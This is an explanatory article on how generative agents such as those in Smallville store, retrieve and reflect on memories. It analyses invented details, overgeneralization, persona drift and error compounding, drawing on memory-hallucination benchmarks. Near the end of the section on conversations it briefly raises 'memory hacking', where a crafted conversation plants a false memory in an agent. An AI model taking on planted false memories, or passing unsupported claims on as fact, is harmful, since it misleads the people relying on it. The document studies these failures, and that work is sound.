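# Invented details, overgeneralization and persona drift in generative agents that reflect on their own reflections

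## How a generative agent remembers and reflects

A generative agent is a simulated character. A language model produces its words and actions from a persona, stored memories and the current situation. The persona describes the identity, traits, values and goals the agent should enact. Researchers place these agents in virtual towns and games, where the agents hold conversations, plan their days and form opinions of one another. A language model retains nothing between calls, so anything an agent appears to know about its own past must come from text that a surrounding program saved and later added to the model's prompt.

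Some of this saved text records events, and some records conclusions the model drew about them, for instance that a neighbour is kind or that the character loves her work. The program saves these conclusions as memories too, and the model later reads them and draws further conclusions from them. Agents with this ability behave more like people with a history, but a mistaken conclusion can become evidence for the next one.

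### Smallville

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, described the best-known design of this kind and tested it in Smallville, a small virtual town in the style of *The Sims* with houses, a college, a cafe, a park and a pharmacy. Twenty-five agents lived there for two full days of game time. The model then behind ChatGPT, gpt-3.5-turbo, generated all their text, because access to the stronger GPT-4 was still by invitation only. The run took several days and cost thousands of dollars in model fees. The researchers caution that phrases about agents going to places or doing things are shorthand for readability and don't imply genuine agency.

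Each agent begins as a one-paragraph description. John Lin's paragraph describes him as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people and lives with his wife Mei, a professor, and his son Eddy, a music student. Among his neighbours, he knows Yuriko Yamamoto well, has never met Carmen Ortiz, and thinks Sam Moore is a kind and nice man. Before the simulation starts, the program splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each piece as a memory.

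These seed memories are the starting persona, and they vary in kind. One of them, "John Lin thinks Sam Moore is a kind and nice man", is a judgement that is not based on any event in the simulation. Park and colleagues expected an agent's summary and behaviour to evolve as newer records filled the memory, so some movement away from the opening paragraph is part of the design, and change alone does not show that anything went wrong.

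### The memory stream

An agent stores everything it observes, concludes and plans in a list called its memory stream. Each entry contains a short description in plain language, the time it was created and the time the system last retrieved it.

The simplest entry is an observation, a memory of an event that the agent perceived directly. At every step of the simulation, the game server sends each agent a report of the people and objects within a preset visual range, and the program saves what the agent perceives. Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the cafe, might collect the entries "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries" and "The refrigerator is empty". Observations include the agent's own actions and its conversations. When John starts talking to Eddy, for example, Eddy's program treats John's opening line as an event that Eddy may react to.

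Most entries in the memory stream are mundane. *Architecting Generative Agents* (Park, 2024), a set of lecture slides on how to build the system, includes a sample of Isabella's stream in which Maria chats with Klaus, a chair is empty, and the same line about Giorgio playing the piano appears three times, all with one time stamp. Raw observations like these are useful as evidence because they contain little interpretation, but an agent that had only these would know mostly trivial details.

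The list also holds two other types of entry, plans and reflections. A plan gives a place, a starting time and a duration for something that has not happened yet and may never happen, such as three hours at a dormitory desk taking notes for a research paper. A reflection is a general conclusion that the model draws from retrieved memories. It describes a pattern that nobody in the simulation perceived, and the program stores it as a new memory. The program searches all three types together when it chooses what to put into a prompt, the text it gives the model.

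### Choosing what to remember

In 2023, the whole stream was too long for the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and irrelevant entries distract a model even when there is room. Summarizing everything worked poorly. When Park and colleagues had the model answer "What are you passionate about these days?" from a summary of all Isabella's experiences, she gave a bland answer about collaborations and cleanliness in a cafe. With a selection of relevant memories, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning events such as her Valentine's Day party.

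The program makes the selection by scoring every memory against the current situation, which it expresses as a query:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

The α's are weights, and in Smallville all of them equal 1.

A memory's recency score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for each game hour since the system last retrieved the memory. If the system doesn't retrieve it again, the score falls to 0.995²⁴, or about 0.89, after a day and to about 0.70 after three days. It takes nearly six days to fall to one half, which is about three times the length of the Smallville run.

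Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory is created. The prompt gives brushing one's teeth as an example of a purely mundane event, and a break-up or a college acceptance as examples of a 10. The model gave cleaning the room a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8. The scale measures "poignancy", so a dull but informative event may score low. The design has no step for revising the number when a small event later turns out to matter.

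Relevance measures how close a memory is in meaning to the query. The program converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a direction, with texts on similar subjects pointing in similar directions. It then takes the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way.

These raw numbers are on different scales, so before adding them the program stretches each component to run from 0 to 1 across the memories under comparison:

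scaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Suppose Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, needs to answer the query "What does Maria Lopez care about?" and his memory stream holds only three memories. The memories and raw values in this table are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as in Smallville.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Recency (raw → scaled) | Importance (raw → scaled) | Relevance (raw → scaled) | Score |
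| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observation: the library desk is unoccupied | 1 | 0.995 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Observation: Maria is telling Klaus about her project | 24 | 0.887 → 0.00 | 4 → 0.50 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Reflection: Maria is passionate about her research | 6 | 0.970 → 0.77 | 7 → 1.00 | 0.74 → 0.90 | 2.67 |

The reflection scores well above the conversation, although the conversation matches the query more closely. If the prompt had room for only one memory, the model would answer from the reflection without the conversation behind it. Much of the reflection's lead comes from recency. The raw recency scores of the newest and oldest memories differ by only 0.11, but scaling stretches that gap to a full point, as large as the gap between the most trivial memory and the most important one. Age therefore counts for more than one would expect from the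 slow decay rate.

Because the scaling is relative, some memory always ranks highest, even when nothing in the stream bears on the question. The program passes on the highest-ranked entries that fit in the language model's context window, and the formula sets no minimum score.

Retrieval also resets a memory's last-access time. In the example, the reflection now counts as recent for the next query, while the conversation keeps ageing. Over a long run, this could give frequently retrieved reflections a lasting advantage over the events they came from. This is an inference from the formula, and Park and colleagues do not report measuring it.

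Later software varies these details. Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, part of an open-source library for simulations with language-model agents, copies the scaling step and handles a case in which the formula above would divide by zero. If all memories have the same value on a component, each receives 0.5, and that component stops affecting the order. But Mesa-LLM counts a memory's age from its creation, so retrieving a memory doesn't make it count as more recent. It also keeps at most 200 entries by default, dropping the oldest, and does not yet compute relevance. A later system described as using "the Smallville architecture" can therefore work rather differently from the original.

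### Reflection, step by step

Adding conclusions to the stream lets an agent draw on connections that no single observation contains. Park and colleagues give the example of asking Klaus to choose one person he knows to spend an hour with. With observations alone, he picks Wolfgang, his dormitory neighbour, because Wolfgang appears in more of his memories than anyone else, even though the two only ever pass each other in the hall. A better answer requires inferring that Klaus and Maria have something in common, since both put hours into their research, though in different fields. Once the system can store conclusions like this, Klaus chooses Maria.

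The example is a good argument for reflection, because counting encounters is a bad way to measure closeness. Human judges also ranked the agents' interview answers as more believable when the agents could reflect, though a believable answer can be false.

The program starts a round of reflection when the importance scores of the latest events the agent has perceived add up to more than 150. This takes about 75 events if they average 2 points each, or about 30 if they average 5, so an eventful day produces more reflection than a quiet one. The Smallville agents reflected two or three times a day.

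To choose a subject for each round of reflection, the program first shows the model the 100 most recent records in the stream and asks for the three most salient high-level questions they could answer about the people and things in them. Klaus's records include his reading of a book on gentrification, his talk with a librarian about his project, and an unoccupied desk. The model's questions include "What topic is Klaus Mueller passionate about?" and one about his relationship with Maria Lopez.

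Each question then becomes a query for the retrieval formula. The search covers the whole stream, so it can return earlier reflections and memories much older than the latest hundred. Park notes in the lecture slides that it can also return plans.

Next, the program numbers the retrieved memories, lists them under the heading "Statements about Klaus Mueller", and prompts the model with the question "What 5 high-level insights can you infer from the above statements?" The prompt also requires the model to follow each insight with the numbers of the statements it is based on. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, "because of 1, 2, 8, 15".

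Finally, the program saves each insight as a new entry in the memory stream, with pointers to the entries the model cited. Retrieval then ranks the reflection against other memories in the usual way. Park and colleagues do not say whether the program requests five insights once per round or once for each of the three questions. If it requests five for each question, a single round can add fifteen reflections, and an agent that reflects three times a day can add up to 45.

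Two features of this procedure favor confident conclusions. First, the question "What topic is Klaus Mueller passionate about?" presupposes that he is passionate about some topic, and the retrieval step then gathers the memories closest to it in wording. A memory of an afternoon when Klaus lost interest and went to the park would probably match the question less well. Second, the model has to supply five insights even if the statements support only two, and the prompt does not ask it to say when the evidence is thin. It is not known how often either feature led to a wrong reflection in Smallville.

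### Klaus Mueller's reflection tree

Since a reflection can cite earlier reflections, these citations form a tree, or reflection hierarchy. Its leaves are observations, and the conclusions become more abstract towards the top. Park and colleagues draw a tree for Klaus that rises from his observations of the world to the notion that he is highly dedicated to his research.

The sample prompt for Klaus mixes observations with reflections. Its first statement, that Klaus is writing a research paper, is an observation. Its second, that he enjoys reading a book on gentrification, is one of his earlier reflections, as Park and colleagues point out. The raw records quoted for Klaus include a plainer sentence, that he "is reading a book on gentrification", so the enjoyment was added later. It is a reasonable guess about a student who keeps reading on his chosen subject, though other evidence, such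 as a deadline, might suggest a different one. In the numbered list, both statements are short present-tense sentences about Klaus, and no label shows the model which was observed and which was inferred.

The wording changes in a similar way further up the tree. One round of reflection yields "dedicated to his research on gentrification", while the top of the tree describes Klaus as highly dedicated to his research. The top-level version omits the subject of the research and adds an intensifier. The difference is harmless for a student with a single research project, but small changes of this kind, repeated over many levels, would produce abstraction drift, a growing gap between the higher-level reflections and the observations beneath them. The Klaus tree shows how such a gap could open, but it is a single example chosen to explain a method and is not evidence of how often this happens.

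### The self-summary

Reflections enter a prompt only when the retrieval formula selects them. The system far more regularly inserts the self-summary, a short description of the agent that it regenerates from the agent's memories. Park and colleagues explain the self-summary in an appendix on optimizations, since reusing it saves writing a new description for each of the many prompts that need one.

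The program builds the agent's summary description by running three retrievals on its memory stream. For Eddy Lin, the queries concern his core characteristics, his current daily occupation and his feeling about his recent progress in life. The model condenses each set of results into a few sentences. The program then joins the three summaries to the agent's name, age and listed traits (for Eddy, "friendly, outgoing, hospitable") and caches the text. It repeats the process at regular intervals and replaces the old version, though Park and colleagues do not say how long the intervals are.

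The agent's name, age and traits stay the same from one version of the self-summary to the next. The rest of the summary depends on which memories score highest at the time. The seed memories from the opening paragraph are ranked against memories of everything that has happened since, including the agent's reflections about itself, so they may be left out.

It can also be hard to tell where a sentence in Eddy's summary comes from. Two of the statements the model summarized are that he studies music theory and composition and that he is working on a new piece. In the summary, he also loves to explore different musical styles and always looks for ways to expand his knowledge. Other statements on the list may well have contained this, but readers can't tell from the summary because the summary prompt, unlike the reflection prompt, does not require the model to cite anything.

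The cached text goes into the prompts used to plan the agent's day, decide whether it reacts to an event, write its dialogue and pick a location for a walk. This creates a feedback loop. If Klaus's self-summary describes a devoted researcher, his plans will tend to send him to the library, where he generates new observations of himself doing research. These support further reflections on his devotion, which are then available for the next self-summary. The observations are true, but they are weaker evidence about Klaus than they appear, because the description helped cause them.

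An agent has no comparable standing description of other people. When John sees his son Eddy walking in the garden, the program queries John's memory about his relationship with Eddy and about what Eddy is doing, and the model summarizes the results. The summary includes the fact that Eddy likes to walk around the garden when he is thinking about music, so John asks how the composition is going. The program makes a new summary from John's memories each time he needs one, and a reflection about Eddy can shape it whenever the search finds that reflection.

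### What the system keeps and what it rewrites

The program appends each observation and reflection to the stream and afterwards changes only its time of last access. Park and colleagues describe no step that deletes a reflection, corrects it or marks it as doubtful. If Klaus concludes on Monday that a neighbour dislikes him and on Tuesday that the neighbour is merely shy, both conclusions stay in the stream, and the retrieval formula determines which one he acts on.

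The system regenerates the self-summary and the short summaries about other agents, and the wording of an old version affects the new one only through the memories that both draw on. The system saves plans in the memory stream, but when an agent reacts to something unexpected, the system rewrites the schedule from that moment on.

This division helps anyone studying errors. Because the observations under a reflection survive, a researcher can follow the pointers down to them and compare the conclusion with the events. The pointers show which memories the model named, but the researcher still has to judge whether the conclusion follows from them. Other memory designs rely on consolidation, which rewrites stored experience into shorter, more general text. If such a system also discards the raw episode, the unabridged record of one experience, the researcher can no longer check the rewritten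 text against it.

Errors in this record take several forms, which need different checks. An embellishment is an unsupported detail added to something the agent does remember, as when Klaus correctly recalls talking with the librarian but adds that she recommended a book, which she never did. An overgeneralization is a conclusion broader than its evidence, usually because it leaves out the conditions under which it held. For example, Klaus works late throughout a deadline week and concludes in a reflection that he always works late. Persona drift is a change in an agent's self-description or conduct away from its starting persona, and it can happen without any false memory. A sociology student who spends two days helping with a party may end up with a self-summary that describes an event planner, even if all the records are accurate.

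## Invented details in what agents recall

Park and colleagues found their examples of embellishment by interviewing the Smallville agents at the end of the two game days. The agents can already answer questions in natural language, and a researcher can compare each answer with the agent's memory stream.

### The interview study

The interview has 25 questions, five in each of five categories. Self-knowledge questions ask the agent to introduce itself or describe a typical weekday. Memory questions ask about people and events, such as who is running for mayor. Plan questions ask what the agent will be doing at a certain hour, and reaction questions ask how it would respond to a hypothetical event, such as its breakfast burning. Reflection questions require some inference, such as which recent acquaintance the agent would like to spend time with and why.

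Each agent's questions received five sets of answers. One came from the full architecture, and three came from ablated versions in which the researchers switched off access to some or all of the memory stream. Crowdworkers wrote the fifth set, one worker per agent, after watching a replay of the agent's life and inspecting its memories. The first author checked that each worker had written coherent sentences in the agent's voice, and other workers redid four sets that failed.

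One hundred evaluators, recruited online, then compared the answers. Each watched a replay of one randomly chosen agent and had access to its full memory stream. They saw one question from each category with all five answers, and ranked the five conditions from most to least believable. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system Xbox Live uses to rate players. Two conditions with equal ratings should each win about half of the comparisons between them.

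| Source of the answers | TrueSkill rating |
| --- | --- |
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

Every difference between two conditions was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory. Park and colleagues don't give their TrueSkill settings, but if they used the defaults, the three-point gap between the top two rows would mean the full architecture wins about 69 percent of direct comparisons.

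They also describe the distance between the top and bottom rows as eight standard deviations. A standard deviation in TrueSkill expresses uncertainty about a rating, not how much the answers vary, and it shrinks as more rankings come in, so the difference may be smaller than it sounds.

### Believability and accuracy

The evaluators scored answers for believability. They could have checked a doubtful claim against the memory stream, but nobody asked them to mark answers as true or false. An invented detail therefore doesn't lower an answer's score if the evaluator misses it, and might raise the score, since specific answers tend to sound more human.

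When Maria Lopez was asked what she might give Wolfgang Schulz for his birthday, the version of her without reflections replied that she didn't know what he liked, despite their many interactions. With reflections, she confidently suggested books or software for mathematical music composition. Park and colleagues present this as a success of reflection, and it may well be the better answer, but a believability ranking would also reward a confident suggestion that had no support.

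All versions of the agents, including the ablated ones, drew on memories from the same simulation, which was run with the full architecture. The versions differed only in what they could retrieve during the interview. Park and colleagues chose this design because separate runs would have diverged and become hard to compare. They expect that it understates the true differences between versions.

Even the version without reflections answered from observations of a town where agents had been reflecting for two days, and those reflections had influenced what they did and said. The study therefore measures how much reflections help when an agent answers a question, but it doesn't show whether reflecting for two days leaves more or fewer false details in the memory stream.

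### The documented errors

Tom Moreno's answer about Isabella's Valentine's Day party is the strangest of the published errors, but it contains no invented details. Tom was not sure there was a party, yet he remembered that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella "at the party, if one is happening". The search had found the memory of their plan to talk but missed the one in which he heard about the party, so his uncertainty matched the memories retrieved. A similar retrieval failure explains why Rajiv Patel said he hadn't been following the election too closely, although he had heard about Sam Moore's candidacy.

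Isabella correctly confirmed that Sam was running for mayor when asked, so retrieval had worked. But she added that "he's going to make an announcement tomorrow", though she and Sam had never discussed any such plan. The model appears to have invented this detail based on what candidates often do. The claim is unsupported rather than demonstrably false, since Sam might have made an announcement. It is also specific enough to affect behaviour, because an agent could believe it and plan to attend.

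Yuriko Yamamoto described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who "authored Wealth of Nations". Park and colleagues attribute this to the model's world knowledge, since an 18th-century economist of the same name wrote that book. The announcement Isabella invented presumably also came from the training data, but from a general pattern about elections rather than a particular fact about somebody else. A designer could prevent Yuriko's error by renaming the neighbour, whereas no comparable change would stop the model from guessing what a candidate will do next. Better retrieval wouldn't necessarily have prevented her error, because accurate memories of her neighbour would still have contained his name.

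A milder case appears in the sample interview with Klaus Mueller. In one answer, Klaus says his fellow student Ayesha Khan is doing her senior thesis on the language of Shakespeare's plays. In another, he recommends a book for her because she "wrote a senior thesis" on the subject, as if the thesis were finished. The difference hardly matters for choosing a book, but it would matter if Klaus were deciding whether to offer her help. The interview doesn't include the memories behind each answer, so the past tense could have come from a stored memory, or the model could have introduced it when writing the reply.

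Klaus also says that he met Wolfgang recently, and that Wolfgang has talked with him several times about his paper and given him great resources. Elsewhere in the same work, Wolfgang is the dormitory neighbour whom Klaus only meets in passing. The first description looks like an embellishment, but a reader can't be sure without the underlying memories, because the two descriptions may come from different points in the simulation or from different runs.

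### How often agents made things up

Park and colleagues report that agents rarely made up a memory entirely and tended to admit when they couldn't recall something. One agent, Klaus, said he wasn't sure who Kane Martinez was. Two counts support this impression.

The larger count comes from asking agents whether they knew each of the other agents and checking their claims against the memory stream. Of 453 answers, 6 (1.3 percent) were hallucinations. This seems slightly inconsistent with the statement that agents in the interviews never claimed experiences they hadn't had.

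Park and colleagues don't explain where the number 453 comes from. Twenty-five agents answering questions about 24 others would give 600 answers in each of the two rounds, one at the start and one at the end. By the end, 74 percent of all pairs knew each other, which is about 222 of 300 pairs and requires 444 "yes" answers. One guess from this arithmetic is that the 453 are all the "yes" answers in the final round, including a few that the other agent didn't return. If so, 1.3 percent is the share of claimed acquaintances that were false, rather than the share of all answers.

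The other count concerns the party and the election. At the end of the simulation, 13 agents knew about the party and 8 knew about Sam's candidacy. The researchers looked for the conversation in which each agent had heard the news and found that no agent had made it up. This covers 19 claims, excluding Isabella and Sam, who knew from the start. The result is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if agents invented such knowledge 15 percent of the time, a sample of 19 independent claims would contain no inventions about one time in twenty.

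More importantly, both counts cover only the central fact in an answer. Isabella knew that Sam was running, so her answer would pass as accurate knowledge of his candidacy even though she invented the announcement. An agent who knew Maria but invented her field of study would also pass the acquaintance check.

Park and colleagues did not count the embellishments. They list them among the most common errors, alongside failed retrieval and overly formal speech, but this is based on one author's qualitative coding of the answers. The published examples show that embellishment happened in Smallville but don't give a rate, and the 1.3 percent should not be used as one.

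### From a conversation back into memory

Isabella's invented announcement could do little damage because she mentioned it in an interview after the simulation had ended. If she had said the same thing in a conversation with another agent, it could have entered the memory stream.

Suppose Isabella tells Tom that Sam will make an announcement tomorrow. When the model writes this line, it can fill a gap with an invented detail, just as it could in the interview. Tom's program then treats the line as an event he has perceived and saves it as an observation. The observation accurately records what Isabella told him, but what it says about Sam has no basis. Isabella's program also records the conversation, so she can later recall her invention as part of her own past.

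The researchers' method of checking for hallucinations would not catch this. If Tom later mentioned the announcement, they would search his memory stream, find the conversation with Isabella and correctly conclude that he hadn't made it up, even though the claim was unfounded.

Accurate news in Smallville travels by the same route. Eddy tells his father, John, that he is having fun with his composition, and John passes this on to Mei with the words "He said", so Mei can tell that the claim came from Eddy. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) examines other memory systems, which compress conversations into stored facts, and finds that consolidation can remove both the hedges and the source. A tentative remark then becomes a plain statement, which the model repeats with confidence even after it has gone out of date. Smallville's stream keeps separate observations, but the short summaries that go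 into its dialogue prompts could drop "Isabella said" in the same way.

Park and colleagues recognise a related danger they call memory hacking, in which a carefully written conversation convinces an agent that something happened when it didn't, but they leave it to future work. They also do not trace any false detail from a conversation into a reflection. The design allows this, since reflections draw on retrieved observations, but nobody has shown from the published Smallville results that it occurred.

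### Errors at each stage of memory

Later researchers have counted memory errors more systematically, mostly in systems built for chat assistants. These systems extract short statements about the user from each conversation, update them when circumstances change, and retrieve some of them to answer later questions. Smallville saves observations without an extraction step, so their error rates don't apply to it directly. The rates are most relevant to the parts of a generative agent that rewrite or interpret memories, such as its summaries, and to the answers it gives.

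Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) built *HaluMem*, a benchmark that tests extraction, updating and answering separately. They used language models to create 20 fictional users, each with a biography, changing circumstances and personal tastes, and to write a long series of conversations between each user and an assistant. The conversations come with 14,948 labelled memories and 3,467 questions. Each user's history is about 160,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) in the medium-length version and about a million in a longer version, which adds unrelated conversations. Eight people checked 700 sessions and judged 95.7 percent of the sampled labels and questions correct.

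Each memory system reads the sessions in order. After a session, the researchers compare what the system stored with the labels, which shows whether an error was present before anyone asked a question. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the answers from the retrieved memories and also graded every stage. The table gives percentages for the medium-length version. Some Zep results are missing because its interface doesn't list all the memories from a given session.

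| System | Labelled memories found | Accuracy of all stored memories | Distractors stored | Updates correct | Updates hallucinated | Answers correct | Answers hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 43.2 | 25.5 | 0.45 | 53.0 | 19.2 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3 | 61.9 | 44.3 | 24.5 | 0.26 | 54.7 | 19.3 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 19.2 | 5.2 | 0.55 | 35.3 | 30.0 |
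| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 55.1 | 62.1 | 0.42 | 67.2 | 15.2 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 48.2 | 16.4 | 1.15 | 54.1 | 22.2 |
| Zep | – | – | – | 47.3 | 0.42 | 55.5 | 21.9 |

**Extraction.** Mem0's accuracy of 61 percent counts each partly supported memory as half a point, so it doesn't mean that 39 percent of its memories were invented. Errors were also much more common in memories on subjects outside the benchmark's labels, which mark the facts a system should keep. Chen and colleagues report a separate score for memories on the labelled subjects, and every system reaches 86 to 92 percent on these. Combining the two scores with the number of memories in each group shows that the remaining memories earned only 4 to 15 percent of the available points.

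The distractors, which are false but plausible memories that the assistant mentions and the user does not confirm, most closely resemble an embellishment that one agent tells another. The five systems with extraction results stored between 19 and 55 percent of them. Memobase stored the fewest, but it also found only 15 percent of the labelled memories. MemOS found the most genuine memories but also stored the most distractors, rising to 71 percent of them in the longer version. In an example of the same problem, the assistant wrongly recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark had supported her. The user refers to Linda and Joseph, but the system stores Mark.

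**Updating.** The very low rate of hallucinated updates is misleading, as Chen and colleagues point out, because most systems had failed to store the original fact and so had nothing to update. Among the updates that GPT-4o graded as either correct or hallucinated, about one in ten of Memobase's was a hallucination, compared with one in 150 for MemOS. A missed update can also mislead, because the old fact stays in place and the model may present it as current.

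An update can also destroy a good memory without any visible sign. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao (2026) gives an example in which a 0.6-billion-parameter model replaces a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking. An 8-billion-parameter model from the same family keeps the fact about the car. The smaller model's output is a valid update command, so a program that checks only the format would accept it.

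At the answering stage, between 15 and 30 percent of answers contained a hallucination. This rate mostly reflects answers that are wrong on the point in question, so it can't stand in for the embellishment rate that the Smallville study lacks. The test leaves little room for embellishment because the prompts ask for answers of no more than five or six words, and GPT-4o, which grades them, is instructed not to penalise irrelevant additions that leave the conclusion unchanged. If the question were "Who is running for mayor?", Isabella's answer would probably count as correct here as well.

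The mix of questions also affects the scores. About 46 percent either ask about something the user never mentioned or contain a false premise. A system with almost nothing in memory can do well on the first type by saying it doesn't know. Chen and colleagues found that all the systems did comparatively well on both types, but much worse on questions that required combining several facts or tracking a change. Several of the people who created the benchmark also helped develop MemOS, the system that scored best on most measures.

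### Locating the source of a wrong answer

Chen and colleagues conclude that errors in extraction and updating carry through to the answers. Their evidence is that systems with better extraction also answer better. This is suggestive, but they compared only half a dozen systems, which differ in many other ways that could also explain the result.

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested causes more directly. They took 467 wrong answers from a system that remembers both text and images, replaced the output of each stage with a correct version, and checked whether the answer became correct. Of the 394 failures whose source they could identify, 34 percent came from retrieval, 18 percent from writing the memory, 10 percent from updating it, and 38 percent from the answering stage. The system used a fairly small model with 4 billion parameters, so the proportions may differ in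 other systems.

Jiang and colleagues also planted errors in memories that had previously produced correct answers. Of the 267 answers that then went wrong, 209 recovered when the researchers restored the missing or altered fact. Another 55 were chance variation or also went wrong after a harmless reordering of sentences. Without checking for these, the researchers would have wrongly attributed about a fifth of the failures to the planted errors.

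The large share for answering suggests that a clean memory store is not enough, and results on HaluMem suggest the same. *MemReader* (2026) reports a system that makes 94.6 percent of updates correctly and misses 5.1 percent, far better than anything in the table above, but MemOS still had the lowest rate of hallucinated answers. *TASK Memory* (2026) defines three ways a model can go wrong even when the stored memory is correct: it can ignore the memory, apply it to the wrong person or thing, or use an outdated version. None of these quite describes Yuriko's mistake, in which the model attached outside knowledge about a famous economist to the neighbour who shared his name.

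It is also hard to catch an unsupported memory before it is stored. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tested automatic checks that compared 391 labelled, model-written memories with the conversation history. Looking at more of the history helped some models keep valid memories, but the checks rejected unsupported ones inconsistently.

Accuracy scores from different papers may not measure the same thing, even on the same benchmark. *NLPG* (2026) lists a "Memory Accuracy" of 86.26 for Mem0. That number matches Mem0's HaluMem score for only the memories on labelled subjects, while the accuracy of everything Mem0 stored was 60.86. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) reports an accuracy of 92.33 percent for another system, LightMem, and combines it with completeness the same way HaluMem combines the narrower score. LightMem's score is therefore probably comparable to Mem0's 86.26, which would make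 its advantage 6 points rather than 31.

HaluMem also tests systems on each question in the session that first makes it answerable, while the relevant memory is recent. *Route to Remember* (2026) adds a test that repeats the questions 20 to 80 sessions later to measure how well each system retains what it stored. Generative agents routinely face this harder condition, since they may retrieve a memory long after the event and use it as evidence for a new reflection.

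## How an error passes from one reflection to the next

Suppose Klaus Mueller has a paper due on Friday. On Monday, his program records that he is reading in the library at 10 pm. On Tuesday, it records him telling Maria that he can't come to dinner because of the deadline. In the next round of reflection, the model overgeneralizes from these two records and writes that "Klaus Mueller works late every night". This example is hypothetical, but Smallville's design allows every step that follows.

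### The path of one overgeneralization

The program saves the conclusion beside the observations without a label. The model will probably rate a statement about Klaus's habits as more important than a record of him reading, which makes later searches more likely to return the reflection.

The reflection can influence both the questions generated in the next round and the records retrieved for them. If it is among the recent records used to generate the questions, the model might generate "Why does Klaus Mueller work so much?" The reflection is then likely to match that question better than a record of Klaus at a library desk would.

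The model may now cite the reflection in support of a new one, "Klaus Mueller puts his work before his friends", which is about his relationships rather than his hours. The program stores pointers from the first reflection to the two observations, but the prompt lists only the statements, so it doesn't show that "every night" was based on two nights in a deadline week.

Each retrieval also refreshes the reflection's recency score, even if the model then doesn't use it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describes a similar risk that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because it ranks higher in retrieval.

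The design limits this process by counting only the importance of events the agent perceives towards the threshold for reflection, so new reflections can't set off another round by themselves. But a stored conclusion can affect more than later reflections. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that a memory may also shape a plan or justify a final answer, and that it becomes an opaque source of evidence if the system doesn't keep the links to its origins.

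### Counting the same evidence twice

A reflection with four citations looks better supported than one with two. In a reflection hierarchy, however, the four cited memories may all rest on the same events. Suppose the model cites these memories for its conclusion that Klaus puts his work before his friends:

| Cited memory | What it is based on |
| --- | --- |
| Klaus tells Maria he can't come to dinner | Tuesday's observation itself |
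| Klaus works late every night | Monday's and Tuesday's observations |
| Klaus is devoted to his research | Monday's and Tuesday's observations |
| Klaus has little time for friends | Tuesday's observation and "Klaus works late every night" |

Following every pointer to the bottom of the tree leads to only two distinct observations, Tuesday's five times and Monday's three times.

If the conclusion starts with even odds and each independent piece of evidence doubles them, four pieces raise the odds to 16 to 1 (a 94 percent probability), while two raise them only to 4 to 1 (80 percent). A language model doesn't necessarily weigh statements this way, and nobody has measured how much repeated support affected the Smallville reflections.

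Counting distinct observations is a better guide, but it can still overstate the evidence because the stream sometimes records the same event several times. *Memory Is a Derivation* uses a stricter rule in its audit than Smallville's prompt does. It checks whether the original interactions support a new memory, and it doesn't count earlier memories as independent evidence for claims drawn from the same history.

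More citations can also make a bad conclusion harder to catch. In controlled tests, the same researchers found that an unsupported claim could be harder to detect when it combined several facts that were each plausible. Their example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job", is supported only if the history shows the move, the job and a causal link between them. Models can also introduce errors by changing when something happened or by treating a plan as something that was done. Mistaking plans for events is an obvious risk in Smallville, where the program stores plans and observations in the same list.

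### How quickly errors could accumulate

The danger of building on earlier reflections can be illustrated with some arithmetic. Assume that each step of reflection adds unsupported content with probability p, independently of the other steps. A conclusion that rests on N steps, counting its own, is then free of unsupported content with probability

(1 − p)^N

This example uses p = 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration. A first-level reflection cites only observations, so N = 1 step. If each higher reflection cites three separate reflections from the level below, N is 1 + 3 = 4 for a second-level reflection and 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 for a third-level one. In a single chain, where each reflection cites one earlier reflection, N grows by only one per level.

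| Level | Steps in the branching tree | Chance it is clean | Steps in the chain | Chance it is clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 95% | 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 4 | 81% | 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 13 | 51% | 3 | 86% |

An error rate that seems low for one reflection therefore gives a third-level conclusion in the branching tree only a 50% chance of being free of errors.

No one has measured p for reflections in Smallville. The nearest available number comes from an audit in *Memory Is a Derivation*, which found that 78 of 391 memories, or 20 percent, were unsupported or contradicted. With p = 0.20, the figure for the branching tree would fall to 41 percent at the second level and 5 percent at the third. But the audit covered ordinary memories of conversations and included no reflections on reflections. It also counted a memory as unsupported if any part of its meaning lacked support, so many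 of the errors may have been minor.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely when the same model writes every reflection with the same prompt. If errors cluster, more trees will be clean for the same average p, and the remaining trees will contain more errors. In the extreme case, where the model errs at every step in a tree or at none, 95 percent of third-level conclusions would be clean.

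Dependence can also make errors more likely, since a model that reads a false memory may be more prone to making another mistake. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, predict that error will grow faster than linearly when an agent repeatedly summarizes its memory and discards the originals. They argue that a stored mistake biases the retrieval that feeds the next summary. Their small experiment found large losses of information but didn't establish whether error grows that fast. In the chain above, the chance of an error grows slightly slower than linearly, from 5 to 10 to 14 percent.

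Some unsupported content is harmless. If only one error in five misleads anyone, the effective p falls from 0.05 to 0.01, and 88 percent of third-level conclusions in the branching tree are free of harmful errors.

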